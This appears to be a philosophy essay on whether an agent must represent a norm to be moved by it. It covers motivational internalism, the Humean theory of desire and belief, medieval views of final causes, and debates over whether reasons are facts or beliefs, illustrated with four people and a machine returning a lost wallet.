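# Must an Agent Represent a Norm to Be Moved by It? Motivational Internalism and Goal-Directed Systems

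## What it means for a norm to move an agent

Motivational internalism is the view in moral philosophy that whoever judges an act right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Motivational externalists reply that a moral judgement motivates only when something else, usually a desire, is also present. The dispute is part of a wider question about how a standard of conduct can affect what happens. A rule against lying changes events only if something in a person, an animal or a machine responds to it, and philosophers disagree about what that something has to be. Some think the agent must have the rule in mind, while others think that habit, training or construction can make the agent respond to the rule without thinking of it.

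In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Connie Rosati starts from an observation few people dispute, that we ordinarily feel some pull towards what we judge right, and that the pull usually shifts when we change our minds. A woman who thinks it right to keep a promise rather than help a stranger feels moved to keep the promise. If she becomes convinced that the stranger comes first, she will ordinarily feel moved to help. Plain factual beliefs seem to lack this effect. Someone can believe that an antibiotic cures a certain infection and feel no inclination to take it. The difficulty is to explain both why moral judgements motivate so reliably and why they sometimes fail to.

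### Four finders of a wallet

Suppose that a man drops his wallet in the street, with his address inside. Here are four ways it might come back to him.

Ruth finds a lost wallet, judges that returning it is the right thing to do, and returns it because of that judgement. Victor makes the same judgement, but he returns the wallet because the owner has offered a reward, and without the reward he would feel no inclination to return it. Dora returns it because she pictures the owner searching his pockets and wants to spare him the worry. She never considers whether returning it is right. In the last case, a machine in a lost-property office reads the address, seals the wallet in an envelope and prints a label. Engineers built it to do this, and it does nothing else.

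The owner could not tell these cases apart by the result. Describing how they differ requires a few terms.

A norm is a standard for what ought to be done or what is good, such as the standard that lost property ought to go back to its owner. A norm that names an outcome to be reached, such as the wallet being back in the man's pocket, is usually called a "goal". An agent represents a norm when it has an internal state whose content is that norm, so that the state can be right or wrong about it. Ruth's judgement is such a state, since she could be mistaken about what finders owe to owners. An agent can represent a norm without accepting it, as when a tourist knows that local custom forbids hats at table but sees nothing wrong with wearing one.

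Motivation here means an inclination to do something, which can be faint and can lose to a stronger inclination. Philosophers usually explain desire by contrasting it with belief in terms of "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so someone who believes the wallet is in the drawer should give up that belief on finding the drawer empty. With a desire, the world is supposed to change to fit the desire. If Dora wants the owner to have his wallet and he does not have it, her desire is not mistaken, and she has something to do about it. In this literature, "desire" includes any wish, concern or other attitude that inclines a person to act.

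### Conforming and being guided

All four finders conform to the norm about lost property because they do what it requires. An agent is guided by a norm only if it acts that way because of the norm. The classic illustration comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which describes a merchant who keeps one fixed price for everybody, so that a child pays the same as anyone else. Kant attributes this honest service to the merchant's self-interest, not to a principle of honesty. Victor returns the wallet from the same kind of motive. Kant called such conformity "contingent and precarious", because a motive unconnected with the norm yields the right act only while the two happen to coincide. He also doubted that anyone could establish the difference by observation, because he thought that even the closest self-examination can never rule out a hidden impulse of self-love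 behind an act that looks dutiful.

Later in the book Kant draws a more fundamental contrast between following laws, as everything in nature does, and acting "in accordance with the representation of laws", which only rational beings can do. He calls this capacity a will. The wallet falls from its owner's pocket according to the law of gravity without representing that law, whereas Ruth acts on her idea of what she ought to do.

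Philosophers dispute what it takes for a norm to move an agent. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language, takes the "representation" of a norm to be an attitude of the agent's own. In a passage quoted in Stout's *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you to do*, he writes that rules "do not immediately compel us, as natural ones do", and holds that we act on our acknowledgement of them. Stout thinks this puts the attitude in the wrong place, because if an agent first forms an attitude to a rule, and the attitude then causes a bodily movement, reason's role seems to end before the agent has done anything.

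Stout's alternative starts by comparing a rational agent with a piece of iron. Iron rusts in moist air, so it is sensitive to moisture, but it is merely subject to the rule that it does so. If scientists wrote a different rule into their textbooks, the iron would rust as before. A rational agent is also sensitive to rules, so its behaviour changes when they change. Stout explains this sensitivity by a second-order rule, roughly that whatever the first-order rules require should happen. An agent whose behaviour is subject to that rule counts as acknowledging the first-order rules. The acknowledgement is real, but on his account it follows from the sensitivity and is not a separate step in producing the act.

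The test about changing the rules is useful whichever of them is right about Kant. If the town council now requires finders to take wallets to the police, Ruth will go to the police station, but the machine will keep posting wallets until an engineer alters it. Ruth will change her route only after she hears about the new rule, and it is hard to see how hearing about it could matter unless it left some trace in her. This favours Brandom, but it does not yet show that the trace must be a state with the rule as its content, or that every agent that tracks a norm must do so in Ruth's way.

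The answer may depend on the norm. Galoob and Hill (2014), in *Norms, Attitudes and Compliance*, argue that complying with certain norms requires the norm itself, or some higher commitment involving it, to enter into the agent's deliberation. Under such norms, an agent who does the right things for unrelated reasons has not complied. The norm of returning lost wallets seems different, since the owner gets his wallet back whatever the finder's reasons.

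### Three claims and how they differ

Three claims about norms and motivation often run together in discussion.

The narrowest account of how a norm moves an agent is motivational internalism. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, states it as an analytic necessity (true in virtue of what the words mean) that whoever judges an action to be right has at least some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this and add that moral motivation needs a further state outside the judgement.

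Internalists can accept that people sometimes fail to do what they think right. The philosopher J. L. Mackie ascribed to Plato the view that knowledge of the good overrides every contrary inclination, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no contemporary philosopher goes that far. Present-day internalists accept that stronger desires can outweigh the motivation to do what one judges right, and they commonly allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Michael Smith's much-discussed version includes an explicit exception, holding that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

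The Humean theory of motivation concerns belief and desire in general, not only in moral cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) states it this way: "Desires are necessary and beliefs are not sufficient for motivation." The theory is named after David Hume, though scholars disagree about whether he held it.

The representation requirement is the claim that a norm can move an agent only if the agent represents it. In his reading of Kant, Brandom clearly states this requirement, at least for rational agents.

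Internalism and the representation requirement both tie motivation to something in the agent's mind, but neither implies the other. According to internalism, judging by a norm is sufficient for some motivation, whereas under the representation requirement, representing a norm is necessary for being moved by it. A lit match dropped in dry straw is enough to start a fire, but fires can also start without a match. Similarly, ordinary fires need oxygen, but oxygen alone isn't enough to start one.

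This pairing assumes cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs and so represent something. Non-cognitivists take moral judgements to be desire-like attitudes, so they can say that judging is enough for motivation without granting that the judge thereby represents a norm. This is a further reason to distinguish the two claims.

Setting the four finders against the three claims gives the following picture.

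| | Motivational internalism | Humean theory | Representation requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth judges and is motivated by her judgement | Fits | Fits if a desire is at work; a counterexample if belief alone moves her | Fits |
| Victor judges, and without the reward has no motivation | Counterexample | Fits | Fits |
| Dora is motivated without judging | Fits | Fits: her concern for the owner is the desire | Counterexample only if the norm moves her, and not just her concern |
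| The machine returns wallets | Fits: it makes no judgement | Fits if it has no motivation, or has a state that does the work of a desire | Counterexample only if the norm guides it without being represented |

The table also gives a proof that no two of the claims imply the third. For each claim, it is enough to find a possible case in which that claim is false and the other two are true.

Victor without his reward is a case in which internalism fails while the other two claims hold. He represents the norm but is unmoved, as a Humean would expect of a man with no relevant desire, and the representation requirement doesn't apply to people whom a norm fails to move. Internalists will object that Victor is impossible as described, or that he does not sincerely judge the act right. He is a version of the amoralist, who is central to much of the internalism debate. But that is an objection to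 externalism, and it doesn't show that internalism follows from the Humean claim and the representation requirement.

Suppose that Ruth's judgement is a belief and that it moves her without depending on any desire. The Humean theory would then be false, but her judgement would still be sufficient to motivate her, and she would still represent the norm that moves her.

Suppose Dora's parents enforced the norm about lost property so consistently that she now responds to a lost wallet with concern for its owner, and that no state of hers has the norm as its content. If we count this as the norm moving her, the representation requirement fails. Internalism is unaffected, since she makes no moral judgement, and so is the Humean theory, since she acts on a desire. A defender of the requirement will answer that the upbringing explains the desire and the desire explains the act, so Dora only conforms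 to the norm. The two sides disagree about what "because of the norm" covers, and the definitions do not settle it. Regress arguments are also relevant, since they aim to show that an agent cannot represent every norm it applies. The same question arises for the machine's goal, and much depends on whether that goal is explicitly encoded. A goal is explicitly encoded if it is held in a separable internal state that is used in choosing actions and that an engineer could change by itself, with the behaviour changing to match.

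One can also reject both internalism and Humeanism. Strandberg points out that externalists need not be Humeans, nor Humeans externalists. Externalists hold that motivation requires something besides the judgement. A desire is the obvious candidate, but the extra state could also be another belief, or a desire that a belief has produced.

Internalism and the Humean theory are independent claims, but many philosophers have thought that together they refute cognitivism. If judging an act right is enough by itself to motivate, and no belief is ever enough by itself, then judging an act right cannot be merely having a belief. Smith accepts the Humean theory but is still a cognitivist. He tries to keep all three views partly by adopting a weaker internalism that makes an exception for irrational agents.

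### Other uses of "internalism"

Some writers use "internalism" more loosely, for any view on which norms act only through something inside the agent, such as desire or awareness. Wiest (2007), in *Why Cannot My Beliefs Fit?*, a student essay, counts both Humeans and their rationalist opponents as internalists because both think motivation comes from within. The contrary view is that external constraints can make us act. The assumption behind this looser usage is common. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, describes the standard view in the philosophy of action as holding that psychological states such as beliefs and desires must be among the causes of what we do, and sets out to challenge it. Internalism in this loose sense concerns what a norm needs in order to have any effect, which brings it close to the representation requirement. An externalist about moral judgement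 can accept it, since Victor's greed and Ruth's conscience are both inside the agent.

Motivational internalism also differs from internalism about reasons, which Bernard Williams defended in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive the person already has or could reach from existing motives by sound deliberation. On this view, Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family presses him to join the army although he hates everything about military life, has no reason to enlist. Williams's thesis is about which reasons people have, whereas motivational internalism is about what happens in people when they judge, and someone who accepts either can reject the other.

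## Does the goal itself move the agent, or the thought of it?

Dora walks to the owner's house so that he will have his wallet back. If someone asks her why, she will name that outcome. But the outcome does not exist while she is walking, and it never will if she loses the wallet on the way. Her goal seems to explain what she does, yet a thing ordinarily has to exist before it can cause anything.

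Aristotle listed the goal, or end, of a process among its four causes, along with its matter, its form and its "efficient" cause, which sets the process going. Medieval writers called the end the final cause. In the seventeenth century Spinoza complained that this doctrine turns nature upside down by treating the later event as a cause of the earlier one. To say that a stone fell from a roof in order to kill a man, for example, is to make his death a cause of the fall. The complaint was already old, and Robert Pasnau, in a chapter of Perler (2001), *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality*, follows it through several centuries of argument about how a mind's grasp of an end could help to bring that end about.

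### Medieval answers to the puzzle

Most of the medieval philosophers Pasnau discusses wanted to go beyond the obvious answer, that Dora's thought of the outcome makes her walk and the outcome itself causes nothing. The Persian philosopher Avicenna (d. 1037) held that an end can exist in reality, as an effect of the action, and in a soul, and that it is a cause only in the soul. When you set out to meet a friend, the meeting has not yet taken place, but it already exists in your mind and can move you from there. Avicenna meant this literally. He thought that the same form could exist both in a thing and in a mind that thinks of it, so that the meeting itself, and not a mental substitute for it, makes you go.

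Thomas Aquinas answered the puzzle in the thirteenth century by saying that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention. A generation later, John Duns Scotus treated it as a dilemma. If the end exists, there is nothing left to achieve, and if it does not exist, it cannot cause anything. He proposed that the end has "objective existence", by which he meant existence as an object of thought, almost the reverse of what the phrase suggests now. The roses a gardener plans to grow are not yet in the garden, so there is still a point in planting them, but they exist objectively in the gardener's intellect and can therefore have effects.

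The twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher Averroes held that the thought of a goal is an efficient cause of action, while the goal itself is the final cause. When a person wants to go to the bath-house, the bath-house in the person's mind produces the desire and the walking. The final cause is the actual building, because that is where the person wants to bathe. In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham agreed that the final cause is the goal itself. He argued that someone who goes for walks for the sake of health wants to be healthy, and does not want health as it exists in her mind. He accepted the awkward consequence that something that does not exist can be a cause, provided that an agent loves or desires it. To those who found this absurd, he replied that they were making the same mistake as someone who infers that Homer exists because Homer exists in somebody's thoughts. Ockham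 conceded that an end "moves" an agent only metaphorically, in the sense that the agent loves the end and acts for its sake.

John Buridan, a slightly later philosopher at Paris, was not satisfied. He began from ordinary speech. An old woman on her way to the market will say that she is going for the sake of buying a tunic. Everyone talks this way, and Buridan thought philosophers should not entirely dismiss it. But he also held that an effect must depend on its cause, and a doctor's efforts to heal Socrates do not depend on Socrates' recovery, since the doctor may do the same things for a patient who turns out to be incurable. His efforts depend on his desire and intention. Strictly, then, the woman should say that her desire to buy a tunic causes her to go. Buridan made an exception for ends that exist before the action, such as God, or the woman herself, for whose benefit she buys the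 tunic.

Buridan's point about dependence seems decisive, though only on the question of causes. If the doctor's state of mind is held fixed, whether Socrates recovers makes no difference to the earlier treatment, whereas a change in the doctor's state of mind may change the treatment a great deal. Pasnau also thinks Buridan has a stronger argument than Ockham, though he suggests a way to resist it. Perhaps the doctor's end is health in general and not this patient's recovery. A doctor cannot try to heal anyone without grasping what health is, so the intention does depend on what health is. But we would then have to explain what an abstract ideal is and how it could cause anything, and Pasnau doubts that this would be an improvement.

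Pasnau (2020), in *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, calls the dispute between the followers of Avicenna and Averroes mainly verbal. Both sides agreed that when someone walks to a bath, her goal is a real bath and the thought of it starts her walking. They disagreed about whether to call the bath or the thought the final cause.

### Condition or ground

The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez, in *De fine hominis* (Sydney Penner's 2011 translation), made the disagreement more precise. He took it as certain that nobody can want a thing without some thought of it. He asked whether the thought is the ground of the moving (the feature in virtue of which the end moves the will) or only a condition that must be met first.

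Suárez compared the thought of a goal to nearness. An efficient cause has to be close to whatever it acts on, but the closeness does not do the acting. A fire will not burn a log on the other side of the room. If someone carries the log to the hearth, the heat burns it, and its position only allows the heat to reach it. In the same way, according to Suárez, thinking of health brings it within reach of the will, and its goodness then draws the will.

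Suárez gave two arguments that the goal itself moves the agent, not the thought of it. First, a sick man wants to be healthy, not to have thoughts about health. Second, thinking about health does not satisfy his desire, as it should if the thought were what he wanted. Suárez allowed an exception for someone who looks at a rose and wants only to go on contemplating it, not to own it. In that case the contemplation is what the person wants, so it is part of what moves them.

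Both arguments are good evidence about what the sick man wants, but weaker evidence about what causes him to act, which was Buridan's question, because the health he wants does not yet exist, whereas the fire in the comparison does. Suárez replied that the end need not exist beforehand, since it moves the will only metaphorically. *Motio Metaphorica* (Penner, 2025) explains that the end draws the will to itself, while the will carries out the physical motion. Someone who sides with Buridan will suspect that calling the end's motion metaphorical means giving up the claim that the end is a cause.

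The comparison is harder to sustain when the agent is mistaken. Suárez noticed that if a man thinks it bad to give alms, then his willing to give them is bad, even though almsgiving is good. He explained that a thought can change the action by presenting a different object to the will. Whether the man sees that object clearly or dimly makes no difference to his end. This distinction between what someone thinks and how he thinks it is sensible, but a mistaken thought can present a goodness that isn't there. It is then difficult to say that the goodness moved him and the thought only brought it near.

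### The archer and the arrow

Aquinas held that everything in nature acts for an end, including things that cannot think. His example was an arrow, which flies towards a target because an archer has aimed it. In his view, things without reason tend towards their ends by a natural inclination that God, who knows those ends, gave them. He included non-human animals because he thought they have no concept of an end and so cannot direct themselves to one. In all these cases, the archer or God has the representation of the goal, and the thing that moves does not need one.

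Aristotle seems to have explained goals in nature without appealing to anything like an archer aiming an arrow. He said that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature, and he compared nature to a doctor who treats himself. Pasnau takes him to mean that natural things have their direction within them and need no outside guidance. In his commentary on the passage, Aquinas assumed that someone must have put the art into the wood.

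Ockham accepted on faith that God has a purpose for everything, but he denied that reason could prove it. In his view, fire heats wood because that is its nature, and someone who follows reason alone will not ask what the heating is for. Ockham credited animals with more than Aquinas did. Pasnau reports that he let them act for ends of their own simply because they desire things, whether or not they have the concept of an end. A hungry dog would then need to have the food in mind, but not to think of it as a goal.

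For these philosophers, a representation can be involved in three ways when a goal affects what happens. The agent's own representation may move the agent, as it does for Avicenna and, in a plainer sense, for Buridan. It may instead be a condition that lets the goal move the agent, as Suárez held. Or the representation may belong to someone else, who made the agent or directed it toward the goal.

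The representation requirement is compatible with both Avicenna and Suárez, so an argument that agents must represent their goals would not show that the representation, rather than the goal itself, moves the agent. The arrow is a counterexample to the requirement only if the archer's aim counts as moving the arrow by a norm. The machine in the lost-property office is similar, because its engineers had in mind that owners should get their wallets back. Whether a designed machine can have such a goal itself is a further question.

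### Facts or beliefs as reasons

Philosophers still have a dispute closely related to the bath-house one, about what sort of thing a person's reason for acting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual answer until about the end of the twentieth century was that reasons are mental states, a view now known as psychologism. Its classic source is a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson, who identified an agent's primary reason with a belief together with a desire or similar attitude. Most philosophers who write on the subject have since abandoned psychologism.

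In *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, Alvarez (2016) defends factualism, the view that all reasons are facts. Suppose Ada goes into college because there is a lecture. A defender of psychologism says her reason is her believing that there is a lecture, while Alvarez says it is the fact that there is one. The difference is easy to miss because "belief" can refer either to a person's believing something or to what the person believes.

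The main evidence for factualism comes from how people deliberate. Ada thinks about the lecture, not about her own state of mind. One exception is a man who notices that he believes light bulbs are spying on him and goes to see a psychiatrist. His reason for going is that he believes it. Like the person with the rose, he is concerned with his own state of mind.

Jonathan Dancy added that nobody could ever act for a good reason unless what moves someone can also be what counts in favour of the act. The lecture, rather than Ada's belief that there is one, counts in favour of her going to college. Defenders of psychologism can reply, as Susanne Mantel does, that what moves Ada need not be identical to the good reason. It may be enough that her mental state has a content that matches that reason.

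Ada still has to know or believe that there is a lecture, and defenders of psychologism count this in their favour. In *Practical Reality* (2000) Dancy suggested that her awareness may be only an "enabling condition", something that must hold for the explanation to work but is not part of it. This is very close to the comparison with nearness, and it faces the same difficulty when the agent is wrong.

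The standard example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has made him believe that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so there is no fact of her infidelity to serve as his reason. One could say that his reason is instead that he believes she has been unfaithful. Alvarez answers that this makes nonsense of his despair when he learns that she was faithful, since it would still be true that he had believed otherwise.

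Dancy and Jennifer Hornsby say instead that Othello's reason is what he believed, although it is false. Alvarez thinks this sounds paradoxical, like saying that Ellie's reason for pushing you is that you are stepping on her toes, although you aren't. She concludes that Othello acts on a merely apparent reason, which is no more a kind of reason than a forged Chagall is a kind of Chagall. Hornsby objects that when Sam goes to a café to meet Ann, who is not there, an onlooker who knows only what Sam believes can tell us Sam's reason for going, so Sam must have had one. Alvarez replies that the onlooker knows what Sam took to be a reason, and that calling it a reason assumes the point in dispute.

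She also separates the reason that motivates someone from the reason that explains what he does. The fact that Othello believes Desdemona unfaithful explains the killing, because a true explanation cannot rest on a falsehood. Dancy once denied this, but by 2014 he had given up the denial. He then held that the explanation of an act like Othello's is that he did it for the reason that Desdemona was unfaithful, and that saying so does not commit us to her having been unfaithful.

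Suppose a second Othello hears the same lies, forms the same belief and does the same thing, but his Desdemona happens to have been unfaithful. By Buridan's test, the belief explains the killing in both cases, and the infidelity adds nothing. But this favours beliefs over facts only because the second Othello's belief is true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who glances at a stopped clock that reads five, when it really is five, and leaves for an appointment. Several philosophers say that the time does not guide this person, who is merely lucky, and that only known facts can guide anyone. That claim is contentious, but the case helps show how a fact can matter. If the clock had been working and the time had been earlier, the person would have waited before leaving. With a working clock, then, the time controls the behaviour across a range of possible cases,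 though always through a belief.

Part of the dispute is again about words. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, points out that Michael Smith uses "motivating reason" for the belief and desire that explain an action, whereas Dancy uses it for the consideration on which the agent acts. Each could accept most of what the other says. But Darwall finds a real difference between having a goal and taking something as a reason, since behaviour can be directed at a goal without being done for a reason.

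### Mackie's charge of queerness

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that nothing has the kind of goodness that would itself draw the will once thought had made an agent aware of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, he thought that an objectively good end would have to attract anyone acquainted with it, whatever that person wanted, as if it had "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". Such values would be "queer", unlike anything else in the universe. *The Argument from Queerness* distinguishes a metaphysical side of this charge from an epistemological one, which concerns how we could know about such values. It also notes that Mackie rejected only values that do not depend on human purposes and institutions, so he could accept that a spade is valuable for digging and that a club's rules forbid smoking. He concluded that moral judgements are beliefs that wrongly presuppose the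 values he rejected.

Realists, who hold that some moral judgements are true, can reject this description of the values they believe in. They can answer the strongest version of the charge, that such values would have to motivate people irresistibly, by allowing for weakness of will and irrationality, as internalists can.

John McDowell compared values with colours. Being red has something to do with how things look to us, yet tomatoes really are red. Perhaps values are also real features that we cannot explain without mentioning human responses. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a tension in this reply to Mackie. On one interpretation it vindicates realism but fails to answer Mackie, and on another it answers him but endangers realism.

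Thomas Nagel said that realists need to believe only in reasons, such as the reason pain gives us to escape it, and not in peculiar entities. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard complains that Nagel rebuts arguments against such reasons and then merely expresses confidence that they exist. But she also defends reasons against a sceptical argument that extends Buridan's treatment of goals to values. The sceptic says that if my thinking that lying is wrong is enough to explain my honesty, we need not suppose that lying really is wrong. Korsgaard replies that the same holds for belief. I believe I am mortal because I am human, and to explain my belief you need only suppose that I take being human to be a good reason for it. If this showed that there are no reasons for action, it would also show that there are no reasons for belief, and so none for believing the sceptic.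 Her reply counters the inference that there are no values because we can explain behaviour without them, but it does not show that values move anyone.

Korsgaard's own answer to Mackie is that everyone is familiar with things that both direct us and get us to act: "They are people, and the other animals." If someone calls your name in the street, you cannot carry on as before, because if you keep walking you are now ignoring them. An animal can make a similar demand by crying out in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says most philosophers find this idea elusive. Korsgaard grants that you might not stop. The caller therefore gives you a reason you have to reckon with, which is less than Mackie's values were meant to do. The call also has this effect only on someone who hears it, so a passer-by wearing headphones keeps walking.

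## Whether belief can move an agent without desire

According to the Humean theory of motivation, if two people share a belief but only one of them is moved to act, they must want different things. In the theory's usual example, Anna and Ben both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty. Anna writes a cheque to Oxfam, while Ben feels no inclination to give anything. If the belief were enough to move a person, one would expect it to move them both.

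This example relies on Donald Davidson's account of action. Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* summarises it as the view that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action in the right way and also make sense of it. Anna wants hungry people to be fed and believes that a cheque to Oxfam will help to feed them. She would not write the cheque if she thought Oxfam would waste the money, or if she did not care who went hungry. Schlosser credits the account with two advantages. It explains the connection between a reason and an action as ordinary causation, and it doesn't require conscious deliberation. Anna may send a cheque every December without thinking about it and still be acting on that desire and belief.

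The example is weak evidence for the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russ Shafer-Landau, who opposes the theory, replies that Anna and Ben may differ in some other belief, or that Ben may have a competing motive. Ben might doubt that aid reaches anyone, for example, or be saving for a house. To rule out these explanations, a Humean would need two people who shared every relevant belief and had no competing motives, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that about a real pair.

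### Hume's argument

Hume gives a more general argument in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. The first concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and without some such purpose the total would not affect what he did. The second discovers causes and effects, and it is how Anna knows that money sent to a charity can provide food. But if she cared about neither the money nor the food, learning that one leads to the other would not interest her. Hume concludes that reasoning directs impulses but does not produce them.

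Hume adds that reason cannot restrain a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also cause actions by itself, which he denies. Later in the *Treatise*, he calls reason "perfectly inert". When people speak of reason struggling with passion, he thinks they have mistaken a calm passion for reason. Benevolence and kindness to children, for example, often cause so little disturbance that they feel like reasoning.

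Hume's survey covers only beliefs about arithmetic and causes. Anna's belief that giving is a duty matters most here, and it does not seem to be either kind. Hume denied that reason could discover such a duty, but that is a claim about morality, which a rationalist will not accept as a premise.

He also held that a passion represents nothing. He says that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being "more than five foot high" does. It follows that a passion cannot be false, and that we can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. But it is hard to accept that passions have no objects. People are usually angry at someone, and Anna's desire is about the hungry. Modern Humeans need a way to distinguish desire from belief while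 allowing that both are about things.

### Direction of fit

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) distinguishes desire from belief by direction of fit. He argues that anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit. A belief, by contrast, is supposed to fit the world, and no state can have both directions of fit. He concludes that no belief can be the state of having a goal, so every motivating reason must include a desire.

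Smith explains the two directions of fit by how beliefs and desires tend to behave. If Anna believes that the grain has arrived and then sees an empty warehouse, her belief will tend to disappear. If she wants the grain to arrive and sees the same thing, her desire will tend to persist, and she may telephone the charity. A single state with the content that the grain has arrived could not tend both to disappear and to persist when she saw the empty warehouse.

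The word "sees" in this explanation is ambiguous. If it refers only to how things look, beliefs often survive seeing something that conflicts with them. An oar half under water looks bent, but we still believe it is straight. If "sees" means coming to accept something by looking, it already involves a belief, so the explanation of belief is circular. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues that we should define the distinction in normative terms instead. We ought to give up a belief that conflicts with the facts, whether or not we do. Desire is harder to define this way, because the world ought not to change to suit a cruel desire. Frost (2012) thinks the whole idea of direction of fit is hopeless because it rests on a mistaken intuition that belief and desire are symmetrical.

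Margaret Little answered Smith's argument in *Virtue as knowledge* (Little, 1997) without rejecting the distinction between directions of fit. She argued that one state could have both directions if each concerned a different content. For example, Anna might be in a single state of believing that feeding the hungry ought to be promoted and wanting the hungry to be fed. She would tend to lose that state if she got evidence that feeding the hungry was no duty, but evidence that people were still hungry would tend to leave it in place and move her to act. Philosophers call such a state a "besire".

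Little's reply seems to succeed against the charge of incoherence, since the two tendencies no longer conflict. But it doesn't show that anyone has besires. A Humean can point to a depressed man who still believes that famine relief is a duty but has lost all inclination to give. If the belief can outlast the motivation, they look like separate states that usually occur together. However, sugar is soluble even in a sealed jar, and perhaps the man's moral judgement similarly keeps its power to motivate him while depression blocks the effect. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar proposal by non-cognitivists that moral judgements are dispositions that need normal psychological functioning to produce motivation.

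### Desires that beliefs produce

Some anti-Humeans hold that a moral belief moves a person directly. Others think the belief produces a desire, and the two together move the person. On the second view, a desire helps move Anna to write her cheque, as Davidson's account requires, but she has that desire because she believes that giving is a duty.

Whether a Humean can accept this depends on what the theory includes. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides it into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and no other mental states. The second, "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Smith does not include the second claim. Sinhababu thinks that without it reason would be the master of the passions, when Hume meant it to be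 their slave. The second claim also matters for what Smith called "the moral problem". Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, describes this problem as a tension between cognitivism, motivational internalism and the Humean theory. If a belief can produce a new desire by itself, then moral judgements can be beliefs that reliably motivate, even if every action requires a desire.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel defended the idea that beliefs produce desires. He called a desire "motivated" if a person arrives at it by deliberation, and "unmotivated" if it comes over them, as hunger does. Philippa Foot, who accepted his argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Nagel grants that we can say the man wants not to be hungry tomorrow, but only because this follows from the fact that the prospect of hunger motivates him.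 On his view, the desire is a "logically necessary condition" of the man's acting on that prospect, but it need not have caused anything. Jonathan Dancy later extended this treatment to all desires.

Pigden replies in *A Niggle at Nagel* that the shopper's desire may follow logically from a description of what he is doing and still be one of the causes of his doing it. He compares this to being a son: if John is a son, it follows from the meaning of the word that he has or has had parents, yet his parents still played a part in producing him. The comparison is convincing, but Nagel's defenders can still say that it is conceptually possible for a belief to motivate someone without a causally active desire. Pigden agrees, but points out that some conceivable things, such as flying pigs, never happen.

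He agrees because he thinks a desire is the basis of many dispositions at once. Someone who wants to avoid hunger will tend to shop if he thinks shopping will help, accept a neighbour's offer of dinner if he thinks that will help, and remove whatever stands in the way. A man could conceivably go shopping to avoid hunger but have no tendency to do anything else about it. He would be acting on his belief without the desire. Pigden calls this psychologically weird and perhaps deeply irrational, but not impossible.

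This account also suggests how to judge Shafer-Landau's best-known case. A student convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, although she doesn't, and enrols in law school. The coursework doesn't interest her, and after a summer of carpentry, which she loves, she drops out. Shafer-Landau thinks her mistaken belief about her own desires most plausibly explains why she enrolled. Humeans answer that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or that perhaps she wanted, without quite realising it, to please her parents or to have a lawyer's pay and prestige. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these explanations more straightforward, but a Humean can suggest a hidden desire behind any action, so the suggestion needs independent support. If the student wanted to please her parents, she should also have been inclined to please them in other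 ways, and law school should have lost its appeal if she had learned that they would prefer a carpenter. The case does not include such details, so it does little to support either side.

In Stephen Darwall's example, Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and goes to university, where she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from lung disease, low pay and employers who break the law to keep out unions. Shocked, she volunteers to hand out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that vivid awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that no earlier desire is needed to explain her action. Sinhababu thinks Roberta already wanted people not to suffer. He takes her shock as evidence of this desire, because desires make us feel displeasure when we learn that things are worse than we wanted.

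Sinhababu considers the reply that Roberta's belief that the workers were being wronged could have caused both her shock and her leafleting. He answers that both sides already accept desires such as hunger and thirst, which reasoning does not create. If desires can also explain what Roberta does, it is simpler not to add another kind of motivation. He applies the same reasoning to a conscientious teacher who stays at home to mark papers when he would love to go to a party. The teacher feels no craving to mark papers, but Sinhababu argues that he is averse to neglecting his obligations. This aversion stays calm because an obligation gives the teacher little to picture. When he thinks of his disappointed students, it becomes stronger and easier to notice.

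Simplicity is a good reason to prefer a theory only if it explains the cases as well as its rivals do, and hunger and a concern for justice may not be the same kind of state. Still, Sinhababu's account predicts feelings and attention as well as actions, which makes it more informative than a rule that whatever moves a person counts as a desire. He claims only that the Humean theory is true of human beings, and he thinks it is not a necessary truth about every possible agent.

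### McDowell on the virtuous person's view

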